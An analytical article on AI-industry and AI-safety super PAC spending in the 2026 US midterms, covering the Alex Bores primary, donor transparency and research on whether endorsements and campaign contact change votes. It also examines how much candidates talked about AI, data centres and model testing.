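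Another group, the Guardrails Alliance, launched five days before the primary and planned advertisements for Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules at $19 million.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who took 39 percent of the vote. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Lasher, but no AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

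So a New Yorker who wanted a representative in favour of the RAISE Act could have voted for either man. To keep supporters of the law out of Congress, Leading the Future would have had to oppose Lasher too, and Public First didn't need to spend $15 million to get a supporter elected. A better explanation comes from Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. He told Rogelberg that both sides were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would attack anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would defend such a person. A signal of this kind has to involve the person who led the effort rather than a co-sponsor.

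In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He was simplifying a little, since Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors, not OpenAI itself.

### Two state legislators and an incumbent

Public First also helped two other people who had written state AI laws, though less visibly. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Public First gave $3 million, one of its network's largest commitments, to a separate committee supporting Wiener's House campaign. Because the money went to another committee, Wiener does not appear in Transformer's list of the candidates on whom Jobs and Democracy PAC spent money.

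In Colorado's 8th district, the network spent $599,445 against Representative Gabe Evans, the Republican opponent of Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law. It did not spend on Rutinel himself. Both Rutinel and Wiener won seats in November.

The group made a different kind of choice in supporting Valerie Foushee, who already sat in the House. She won her March primary in North Carolina against Nida Allam, a progressive. Foushee was already one of the leaders of her party's commission on AI, whereas a challenger with a good questionnaire answer can only promise to work on the subject. If Foushee had lost, the group would have had to start again with a new member. But supporting an incumbent against a progressive can annoy the people on the left who are most hostile to the AI industry.

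### Whose interest a safety endorsement serves

Anthropic sells AI models and would have to obey any law that Public First's candidates passed. Critics have suggested that the company is pushing policies that would benefit its business. Mandatory testing could cost a large developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities less than it would cost a smaller rival. Limits on chip exports, which helped De La Cruz and Senator Pete Ricketts win the support of the network's Republican arm, could also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

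According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station carrying NPR's report, Anthropic said it also made the gift because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It added that opponents of regulation had already received vast resources. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections, and that a spokesman said it was for educating the public about AI policy.

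Even with this condition, Anthropic's gift could increase election spending. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections. Once Anthropic paid for the education, the group could move other donors' money to elections. Election spending would then rise, even though none of Anthropic's money bought campaign advertisements. This doesn't mean that Anthropic or the group broke the condition.

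A better defence is that Anthropic isn't the only source of money. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps run the network, said it had also received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. Many AI workers also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. These came from about 70 people, who gave an average of over $12,500 each. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed to work on safety. People who want stricter rules for their own employer are not obviously trying to increase its profits, although some may own shares in it.

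None of this settles whether a particular endorsement is a sincere judgement about safety. The charge would be much weaker if Public First spent money to elect someone who wanted a rule that Anthropic opposed, but no clear example has appeared so far. Until one does, voters would do better to look at the rule a candidate supports than at who paid for the advertisement, because a testing law can be good even if a company gains from it.

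### Donors and payees that voters can't see

Public First Action asks AI companies to be open, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. But as a 501(c)(4), the group does not have to name its donors, and it declined to discuss them. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money the super PACs had received by then must have come from unnamed donors other than Anthropic, because Anthropic's gift could not be spent on elections.

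By 30 September, Public First Action's contributions had grown to $15.4 million for the Democratic arm and $7.9 million for the Republican one. The total, $23.3 million, was about four-fifths of everything the two PACs had raised. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from other donors, most of whom are not publicly known.

A defender could reply that companies should disclose safety tests because a hidden danger in a model can hurt people who never chose to use it, while a donor's name doesn't show whether a model is safe. Some donors may also work at AI companies and fear for their jobs. These are reasonable points, but voters still can't tell whether the people paying for a safety endorsement have a financial stake in it. The group could answer much of the objection by naming everyone who gave more than, say, $100,000 for election work, and by letting staff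 at AI companies name their employer but not themselves.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors but less open about who receives the money. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had hidden the firms that did their work by putting more than 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. Birnbaum (2026) reported the complaint when the two had spent about $13 million on primaries. By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The complaint is an allegation, and the law may permit the arrangement.

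The network's nonprofit can keep its donors private too. NOTUS explains that a group like Build American AI may name candidates and judge them on AI in its ads. As long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file an annual statement of the total it raised.

### The cost of backing both parties

Both networks keep a separate committee for each party, so that a Republican candidate's supporters see help coming from a Republican group. Supporting both parties becomes difficult in November, when they compete for the same seats.

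Campaign spending on AI safety can conflict with party loyalty, as it did in Florida's 25th district. Defending Our Values PAC spent $857,000 to support the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer then faced the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. A local Democrat who wanted strict AI rules found that the safety network had backed the Republican. Republicans had a similar complaint in Colorado, where the same network attacked one of their incumbents. With control of the House at stake, party leaders may remember this spending longer than anyone's views on AI audits.

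The usual reply is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made this point after the election when he urged anyone serious about regulation to build "a broad coalition". He was needling his opponents, but he is right about the votes, and the same threshold applies to preemption. Neither party is likely to have 60 senators soon, so a safety group with allies in only one party can at best get bills through the House.

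The Guardrails Alliance took the opposite approach. Thomas told The New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, according to Blavity. Few Republicans would want support from a group that talks like this. But the group opposed candidates from both parties. The two House candidates it spent the most against were Jimmy Gomez, the Democratic incumbent in California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana whom American Mission supported.

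Both of the larger networks reduced the problem by doing most of their work before November. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future said it got more for its money in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI. Spending in primaries also avoids a direct choice between the parties, though a group that helps a primary winner has still helped that party's nominee.

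### When industry support became a charge

In April, advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject help from Leading the Future, citing public worries about children, jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies. Candidates could not send the money back, because a super PAC spends independently of campaigns. But they could denounce the spending, and opponents could ask those who hadn't why they were staying quiet.

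The progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that shows which candidates Leading the Future supports or opposes and how much it has spent. The group's policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, said that candidates such as Ritchie Torres who say they favour some regulation while receiving heavy support from the AI industry had "lost credibility". The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) collected the super PACs' advertisements so that voters could see who had paid for them.

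Candidates in both parties made the charge. Doug Fiefia, a Republican running for the Utah state Senate, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The nickname was about data centres, not donors, but Leading the Future's committees spent about $5.2 million on Graham, partly through the arm it had set up for supporters of data centres. After the election, Bores told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler that an alliance with "the worst parts of the AI industry" was "kryptonite for a campaign" (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*), though he had good reason to want this to be true.

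The criticism also reached the donors. In September Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, the same amount he and his wife had already given, after the Bores race prompted strong objections from OpenAI employees. In mid-October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given $500,000 to the Democratic arm, distanced himself from the network and said through a spokesman that he would not donate again. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman's decision probably made little difference to the 2026 campaign, since Leading the Future finished it with just over $20 million unspent. It may matter more in 2028, when the network intends to spend again.

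Trackers can mislead as well. AI Money Watch follows only Leading the Future, so someone who looked up Bores would have seen the attacks on him but not the larger sum that Public First spent supporting him. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a broader tracker that covers both networks and the employees of major AI companies, and updates automatically from FEC records every six hours. Even complete records can give voters the wrong idea of a candidate's views on the industry. Citation Needed's *Elections* shows $112,750 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who warned in November that tech titans were building bunkers while telling everyone that their own invention risked human extinction.

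## Whether endorsements change votes

An endorsement can win someone's vote only if that person hears about it, has some idea of what the endorsing group stands for, and cares enough about the subject to change a choice that also depends on party, prices and much else. Most voters don't meet all three conditions.

In a hypothetical House primary with 100,000 voters and invented numbers throughout, a little-known AI group announces its endorsement in a press release, and 5 percent of voters hear of it. One in five of those knows what the group wants, and one in ten of those who know switches to the endorsed candidate, for a gain of 100 votes. If the group instead pays for mail that reaches half the voters, and 60 percent of them understand its position, the same rate of switching gains 3,000 votes, enough to decide a close primary. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that people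 read political mail and nobody switches the other way.

Political scientists have tested some of the steps by which an endorsement might change votes. None of the studies below involved an AI group, so applying their findings to one takes some judgement.

### Groups that voters recognise

In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance reform. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that those who knew little about the measures but knew which side the insurance industry was on voted much like those who understood the details. They could work out their own interest from the industry's position.

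This result is encouraging for anyone who issues endorsements, but it comes from a survey, and people who know where an industry stands may differ in other ways from people who don't. Lupia's measure of knowledge was also flawed because leaving a question blank could raise a voter's score.

Primary voters, like voters on a ballot measure, can't rely on party labels. But drivers have a fair idea of what an insurance company wants, while few people could say what Public First or Leading the Future wants, and the groups' names don't help. The closest equivalent to Lupia's cue in 2026 was probably the knowledge that AI executives had paid for an advertisement, a fact that opponents of Leading the Future worked hard to spread. Even that cue doesn't help voters choose between candidates when people from the AI industry are funding both sides, as they were in the Bores race.

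An endorsement can also lose a candidate votes if voters recognize the group behind it. *Educating the Least Informed* (Arceneaux and Kolodny 2009) reports a field experiment from 2006, when a well-known liberal group endorsed Democrats in two close races for the Pennsylvania state house. The group sent canvassers to randomly chosen voters among its core supporters and Republicans it thought might be open to persuasion, and the experiment compared them with similar voters who were not contacted. The Republicans used the endorsement as a reason to vote against the candidate.

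A group that explains itself well also informs the people who disagree with it. In a general election, a safety group that voters associate with the left could lose its candidate some votes by canvassing Republicans. This risk may be small for now, because AI safety isn't yet clearly associated with either party and Public First's Republican arm has a conservative-sounding name, Defending Our Values PAC. A Democratic primary has few Republican voters to put off, but some progressives might turn against a candidate if they learn that an AI company is a major donor to the network supporting her.

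### Groups that voters have never heard of

Unlike that Pennsylvania group, most AI groups are almost unknown. In *Heuristic Projection*, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023) studied what people do with a cue from a group whose politics they don't know. In October 2017 they asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative various interest groups were. They used the 45 groups with the largest campaign receipts in 2016, which should have been among the easiest to recognise. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know", and another 15 percent put the group in the middle, which can also mean the respondent didn't know. People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

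Those who did guess tended to assume the group agreed with them. Liberals most often rated the groups liberal, while conservatives most often rated the same groups conservative. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz call this heuristic projection.

After registering their predictions, the researchers then ran an experiment on 3,958 people in February 2018 and repeated it on 3,892 others in March 2020. They showed people the actual score an interest group had given their own House member and asked them to guess how the member had voted on eight or nine bills. A score from the League of Conservation Voters, for example, ought to help someone guess a vote on spraying pesticides near waterways.

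The scores hardly improved people's guesses. Without a score, people in the first survey guessed right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seeing a relevant score made them 0.3 percentage points less accurate in the first survey, a difference that could easily be chance, and 1.7 points more accurate in the second. Almost all of that gain came from the scores of one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works on LGBT rights.

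The scores did change how much people liked their representative. In the second survey, people who saw a good score supported the member 0.15 standard deviations more than people who saw a bad one, on a scale where Democrats and Republicans differ by about one standard deviation. Whether the group shared their views made no detectable difference. On average, then, someone who wants higher taxes on the rich would think better of a representative after seeing a high score from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against taxes.

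Even this modest effect is probably larger than that of an endorsement, because it compares a good score with a bad one, and most groups say nothing about the candidates they don't endorse. In the first survey, Broockman and colleagues also compared a good score with no score. The good score raised the number of bills on which people thought their representative agreed with them by about 0.16, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

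An unknown AI safety group may therefore give its candidate a slight lift among voters of every opinion, including those who would dislike its policies if they knew them. The lift is likely to be larger in a primary, where voters have less other information. But the same effect helps the other side just as much. A voter who wants strict testing of AI models may see the name Leading the Future at the end of an advertisement and assume that the group wants strict testing too. If a safety group's candidate wins this way, the group can't claim that voters chose AI safety.

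These were surveys in which people answered minutes after seeing the score. Broockman and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives a real campaign with competing messages. They also cite other research in which people drew the right conclusion once somebody told them about the group. That is a reason to send mail describing the group and its aims rather than just showing its logo, as long as the recipients are likely to agree with the group.

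### Primaries and general elections

Field experiments measure effects on election-day votes better than surveys do. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own. The nine, run in 2015 and 2016 with the national canvassing organisation Working America, increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election.

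The experiments compared individual voters within the same election, so the result can't be due to campaigns persuading people but cancelling each other out. An opponent who doesn't know which voters a campaign has contacted can't aim a reply at them alone. Kalla and Broockman think the reason is that by the autumn voters have a party label to follow and have already learned whatever else they want to know from the news.

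Neither condition holds as firmly in a primary, and they found that campaigns can have meaningful effects in primaries and on ballot measures. So an AI group with money for only one round of mail should send it before the primary. Mail in October announcing its endorsement would probably change few votes, or none. Both big AI networks did most of their work before November, which the research supports.

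In general elections, contacting voters many months ahead often seemed to work when researchers measured the effect straight away, but the effect had faded by election day. Kalla and Broockman expected that the effect of early contact might fade in primaries as well. If so, a February advertisement for an August primary would win few votes.

Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade people close to a general election when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding the few voters whom this might move. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded. In one state, choosing doors this way gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing them from polls and experience. An AI group might manage something similar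 against a candidate who wants to override every state AI law and put nothing in its place. It would first need an experiment large enough to find the voters who object to that position, which is beyond the means of a group the size of the Center for AI Policy.

There is less evidence on television and online advertising, where the AI networks spent much of their money, but Kalla and Broockman's best guess for its persuasive effect in general elections is still zero. Their result doesn't cover turnout, which campaigns can raise, or the effect of a candidate taking a different position. A group may help a candidate more by sending volunteers to get existing supporters to the polls than by trying to persuade other voters.

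### The win records of 2026

After an election, groups count how many of their candidates won and seldom cite experiments. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives such a count for early July, when many states had held their primaries, and NDTV Profit gives one for the days after the general election.

| | Primaries, by early July | Elected to Congress, early November |
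|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won in 10 of 11 races | 10 of 17 candidates |
| Leading the Future | 25 of 28 candidates, with two still to face voters | 41 of 48 candidates, with two races uncalled |

One of the two uncalled races was Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Depending on the results of those two races, Leading the Future's final total is 41 to 43 wins, a win rate of 85 to 90 percent. Public First's win rate was 59 percent.

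Public First's record looked much better in July because a win then meant only a nomination. In Alabama's 2nd district, its network spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary. He won the nomination but lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though a new map favoured Republicans, so he counts as a success only in a tally of primaries, not of new members. Public First's list had also grown since July, when Bores was its only loss.

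The total also depends on what counts as backing a candidate. CNBC left Bores out of Leading the Future's 28 candidates because the group had opposed him without supporting anyone else in the race, so its record omits its most expensive fight. Bores counts as one of Public First's seven losses, although it spent far more on him than on any other candidate.

A success rate can look quite different when it is measured in dollars instead of candidates. White's *Election results* covers spending by the AI and crypto super PACs in primaries for 88 of the seats at stake in November. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side. They tended to win where they spent little and did worse where they spent a lot, as one would expect if many of the cheaper contests were never in doubt.

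The smaller Guardrails Alliance could also claim a good record. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and still more against Aaron Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez in California. All three lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reports by WIRED and TechCrunch. Buckhout and Flint were Republicans in a bad year for their party. That shouldn't have hurt Gomez, a Democratic incumbent, but incumbents sometimes lose even when no AI group spends against them, and one defeat can't show what the money added.

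### Expected wins with no effect at all

A group can easily get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. For example, a group might back 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight in even races. Even if it changed no votes, it could expect 38.8 wins from the safe seats and four from the even races, for a total of 42.8 out of 48, or 89 percent. These odds are invented, but the total is very close to Leading the Future's actual record.

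Now suppose the group is quite effective, and its support raises a candidate's chance of winning an even race from 50 to 60 percent. Its expected number of wins rises only to 43.6. Luck alone would typically move the total by almost two wins, so nobody could tell this group from one with no effect by looking at its record. Even if the group backed only candidates in even races, it would need to back about 100 of them to have roughly a 50 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

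We don't have the odds for all of Leading the Future's candidates, but Stan cites WIRED's finding that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The crypto groups whose methods it copied had done much the same two years earlier. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the example of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024, 32 were incumbents, and forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

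Groups with opposite aims can both have good records in the same election. Of 185 candidates backed by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) and other pro-Israel committees, 169 (91 percent) won in November, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026), even though AIPAC and its allies had lost a Michigan Senate primary on which they spent close to $30 million. The US Campaign for Palestinian Rights Action, which has the opposite aims, also reported that most of its candidates had won. Voters can't have been following both groups' advice on Israel, so most of these candidates presumably won for other reasons.

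Public First's 59 percent win rate is also weak evidence that it failed. A group that wants to change who sits in Congress has to enter races it might lose, and one that won 98 percent of the time would probably be wasting its money. A fairer test would compare its candidates' results with their odds before the group got involved. Even this can mislead, because a group may have private polling and join a race when it sees its candidate rising.

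A group could measure the effect of its own endorsement by running an experiment in a primary. It would mail the endorsement to a random half of the households on its list and survey people in both halves after the vote. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect, it would need answers from roughly 4,400 voters in each half, or fewer if it also interviewed the same people beforehand. The experiment would cost a lot for one House race, but little compared with the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores.

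### The swing to the Democrats

The expected total of 42.8 assumes that luck in one race is independent of luck in another, but a national swing moves all the close races in the same direction. Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, had asked his readers to donate to a list of candidates, most of whom won. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), he notes that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. That helped any list made up mainly of Democrats, however its author had picked them.

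Suppose the margin in each race usually differs from the forecast by about five points, and the whole country then swings four points towards the Democrats. In the eight races that looked even, a Democrat would have a 79 percent chance of winning and a Republican would have a 21 percent chance. For simplicity, the chance in safe seats stays at 97 percent.

| The eight candidates in even races | Expected wins among the eight | Expected wins among all 48 |
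|---|---|---|
| Either party, with no swing | 4.0 | 42.8 |
| All Republicans, with the swing | 1.7 | 40.5 |
| All Democrats, with the swing | 6.3 | 45.1 |

In these examples, the group's record can vary by more than four wins depending on which party's candidates it chose, even though it changes no votes. Leading the Future's 41 to 43 wins are well within that range.

Something like this happened in the real competitive races, where White concluded that the AI and crypto industries "got clobbered." On the morning after the election, she counted 12 races that already had a winner and had drawn spending from AI or crypto groups. AI groups were active in nine of them. The side the groups supported lost nine of the 12, and one was mixed because AI groups had spent on both sides.

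But 11 of the 12 races were between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won all 11, so party alone would have predicted those results without any information about the money. The one clear success for AI safety money among the 11, Manny Rutinel's defeat of Representative Gabe Evans in Colorado, fits this pattern, as does Marques's loss in Alabama. In the other race, in Nebraska, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts beat an independent.

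The pattern also explains why some groups look ineffective. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Its spending ranged from about $81,000 in Kansas to just over $1 million in Michigan. The group may have been ineffective, but its candidates could have lost even if it was very good at persuading voters.

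The South Carolina result is a little harder to dismiss, because Republican senators don't normally lose there even in a bad year. Annie Andrews's attacks on "Data Center Darline" may have seriously hurt Darline Graham. If so, they are evidence that AI can matter as a campaign issue, but not that a group's endorsement changes votes.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

After Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, Nathan Calvin argued that the AI money spent against Bores had helped him. Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Calvin's view, a backlash against the attacks then brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. If Calvin is right, other politicians have little reason to fear the industry's spending.

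NDTV Profit interpreted the same result the opposite way, suggesting that Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's "highest-profile achievement". Both interpretations require guessing what would have happened without the attacks.

Axios doesn't say which poll Calvin meant or when it was taken, and no dated poll confirming the single-digit figure has been found. The figure is still plausible, because Bores was the network's first target and it became involved early, when most Manhattan voters would not yet have had an opinion about a state assemblyman.

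That is also why the figure is weak evidence. In a crowded primary, early polls mostly measure name recognition. Suppose an early poll had put Bores at 8 percent, Micah Lasher at 12 percent and the other candidates combined at 20 percent, with 60 percent undecided. If the undecided voters then split the same way as everyone else, Bores would finish with 20 percent without having persuaded voters at a higher rate than his rivals. Undecided voters making up their minds could account for more than half of a climb from single digits to a strong second place.

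Public First also spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, and other groups spent money to support him too. Such spending can work in primaries. Bores also ran his own campaign, could point to his work on New York's AI law, and got national press coverage because of the attacks. All of this helped him over the same months, so we can't tell from a rise in the polls how much each contributed.

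Calvin's claim also conflates two questions. The first is whether the attacks made voters who saw them like Bores more. There's no evidence here that they did, and they may well have cost him votes. The second is whether he would have done worse if Leading the Future had ignored him. That could be true even if every attack advertisement worked as intended, because Public First would probably not have spent $15 million on one assemblyman without the attacks.

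Calvin thought it was significant that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the defeat. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said. But the network had little to celebrate because the winner had also sponsored the AI law, and boasting about a defeat that had angered many people would have been unwise anyway.

Polls from just before and just after the first attack advertisements would help test Calvin's account, especially if they reported how many voters had heard of each candidate. The account would be much stronger if Bores gained faster than Lasher among people who already knew both men, and did so before Public First's money arrived. A sudden jump in small donations after Leading the Future named its target would also support it.

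If Bores did well because voters themselves recoil from industry attacks, the next candidate who writes an AI safety law is fairly safe. But if he did well because a friendly network outspent the attackers, that candidate's protection depends on the network's budget. Excluding Anthropic's restricted gift, Public First Action had raised about $60 million by the end of June, enough to defend only four candidates at $15 million each.

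## Whether candidates say or do more about AI safety as a result

Questionnaires and endorsements could be worth the effort even if they move few votes, as long as they get candidates to talk about AI safety or act on it in Congress. Candidates talked about AI far more in 2026 than in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy found that only 4 of 30 campaign websites had a clear position on it. But most of the talk was about data centres, especially their effect on electricity bills.

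### What candidates said about AI in 2026

*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data centre advertisements during the general election, according to the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats spent $140 million of it and Republicans $28 million. Almost all the advertisements were negative, and when the reporters asked AdImpact for one that made an openly positive case, the firm couldn't find any. Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that AdImpact expected political advertising of every kind to reach $11.6 billion over the whole election cycle. Data centre advertisements in the general election therefore made up roughly 1.5 percent of that expected total, and including the primaries would raise the share slightly.

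Up to August, most of the data centre money went to races for governor. These races received about $32 million, compared with $8 million for the House and $5.3 million for the Senate, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). That makes sense, because states and towns decide where companies may build. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting new data centres. So candidates were talking most about a part of AI policy over which Congress has little control.

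Electricity prices were the usual complaint. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, promised in an advertisement to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates", and a PAC supporting him paid more than $2.5 million to air it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study in which candidates' own posts about data centres went from mostly positive to clearly negative between 2024 and 2026, with Republicans' posts more negative than Democrats'.

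Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) covers 20,751 advertisements. In January, 42 percent of them supported data centres and 31 percent were critical. By October, 3 percent were supportive and 57 percent were critical. Pew's researchers used a language model to sort the advertisements by topic and checked it against 300 that people had classified. Between late July and late October, 30 percent mentioned large corporations, 24 percent energy use, 17 percent the environment and 15 percent water. Jobs came up disproportionately in advertisements that supported data centres, so those mentions probably referred to jobs created by construction rather than jobs lost to AI.

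Pew's topics did not cover danger from AI itself. The researchers would have included an advertisement about companies losing control of their models only if it also mentioned data centres, and even then they had no category for its main point.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), the widest count, lists 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about what it calls tech accountability. Democratic campaigns ran them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28. Tech Oversight searched television captions and online advertising libraries for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". Its listed search terms don't include "AI" or "artificial intelligence", though it found a few advertisements about AI's dangers and others about insurers using AI to deny health care. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants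 Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. The count may still have missed some races, because the group's monitoring service doesn't record streaming television.

*AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports another count, by the Absecon Group, of more than 700 candidates who had run digital advertisements about data centres. These figures cover the data centre fight well, but only partly cover how often candidates mentioned children. They don't measure how many candidates talked about catastrophic risk, the issue several of the safety groups care about most.

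### Mallory McMorrow's campaign in Michigan

One Senate candidate, Mallory McMorrow, did go further. In February, her proposals were about classroom phones and chatbots posing as professionals. Later in the campaign she released a much fuller plan, which Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks* describes. Under it, companies that automate jobs away would pay for retraining, and a "token tax" on companies using AI would help fund food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The next day she added stronger controls on chip exports, a requirement to keep humans involved in medical, hiring and military decisions, and reviews of the most advanced models by government or a third party before release.

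That last proposal is close to what AI safety groups ask for, so it would be useful to know where McMorrow got it. Transformer reports that she had met AI workers and researchers, who told her about risks to jobs and medicine but also existential ones. She also said voters had been asking her about AI throughout the campaign. In Antrim County, which Trump had won by more than 24 points in 2024, a Presbyterian minister said AI was among her own greatest concerns. A construction worker wanted to be sure that the data centre he was building wouldn't be used to watch him or to kill children in another country.

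This account doesn't involve a questionnaire. McMorrow may well have received one, since Public First Action had announced that it would send one to Senate candidates, but her conversations with researchers and voters are enough to explain the change. Those conversations also took more of her time than a form would have. A group that wants candidates to understand pre-release testing might do better to arrange such meetings than to send more questions.

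McMorrow's rivals didn't copy her AI agenda. Abdul El-Sayed's was about how data centres affect electricity costs and tap water. Representative Haley Stevens had pushed a bill to help small businesses use AI and had backed funding for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer judged both agendas less comprehensive than McMorrow's.

McMorrow suspended her campaign on 5 July, a month before the primary. The biggest factor was outside money for Stevens, including millions from AIPAC, according to a person with direct knowledge quoted in *Democrat Mallory McMorrow Suspends U.S. Senate Campaign* (Rajkovic, 2026). McMorrow's name was already on the absentee ballots, and she still received about 61,000 votes (Michigan Public, *McMorrow endorses former primary opponent Abdul El-Sayed, calls for unity*, 2026). El-Sayed beat Stevens by a little over 14,000 votes, and the Republican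 nominee, Mike Rogers, lost in November. AP's *Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate primary* (2026) lists El-Sayed's main issues as public health insurance, military aid to Israel and campaign finance.

The money that hurt McMorrow had nothing to do with AI, so AI safety shouldn't be blamed for her campaign's failure. But there is little sign that it helped her either. She told Michigan Public that her supporters had split almost evenly between her two rivals, El-Sayed and Stevens. El-Sayed was much more critical of the AI industry, so if AI had drawn people to McMorrow, more of them would probably have moved to him. This is only weak evidence, because El-Sayed and Stevens also disagreed about Israel and many other issues.

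### Advertisements that left AI out

Super PACs created to influence AI policy often advertised on other issues. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas, which called him a "Trump conservative". The advertisement didn't mention AI directly, though it included a line about promoting American technology investment to beat China. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* reports that AI super PACs filled local media with advertisements on immigration, public safety and the cost of living. Gadget Review is a consumer technology site and a weak source on campaign finance, so its report doesn't establish how common such advertisements were or whether the two big networks ran them equally often.

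Campaigning on issues other than AI makes sense if the aim is to elect an ally. Suppose a super PAC wants Adams in Congress because she supports mandatory testing of AI models. If 5 percent of voters in her primary would vote based on AI and 40 percent based on immigration, the super PAC would do better to spend its money telling voters that Adams is tough on the border.

But none of those voters has heard about testing. Adams's opponent, Baker, never had to work out a position on it, and Adams's new colleagues will conclude that she won on immigration. When the testing bill comes up, she can't tell them that her district elected her to pass it. The group has gained one vote in the House, but the issue is no more prominent than before.

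News about the money drew more attention to the issue than the advertisements did. Axios noted after the June primaries that the industry's fundraising had made AI more visible to voters. McMorrow mentioned Leading the Future several times on the campaign trail, although it hadn't spent anything in her race. "Telling people what the money is makes that money toxic," she told Transformer. In North Carolina, an advertisement collected by Tech Oversight attacked Laurie Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her.

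Leading the Future may therefore have done more than any questionnaire to make AI a campaign topic, by giving candidates something to campaign against. But the issue it raised was rich people buying elections, and a voter can be angry about that without having an opinion on whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

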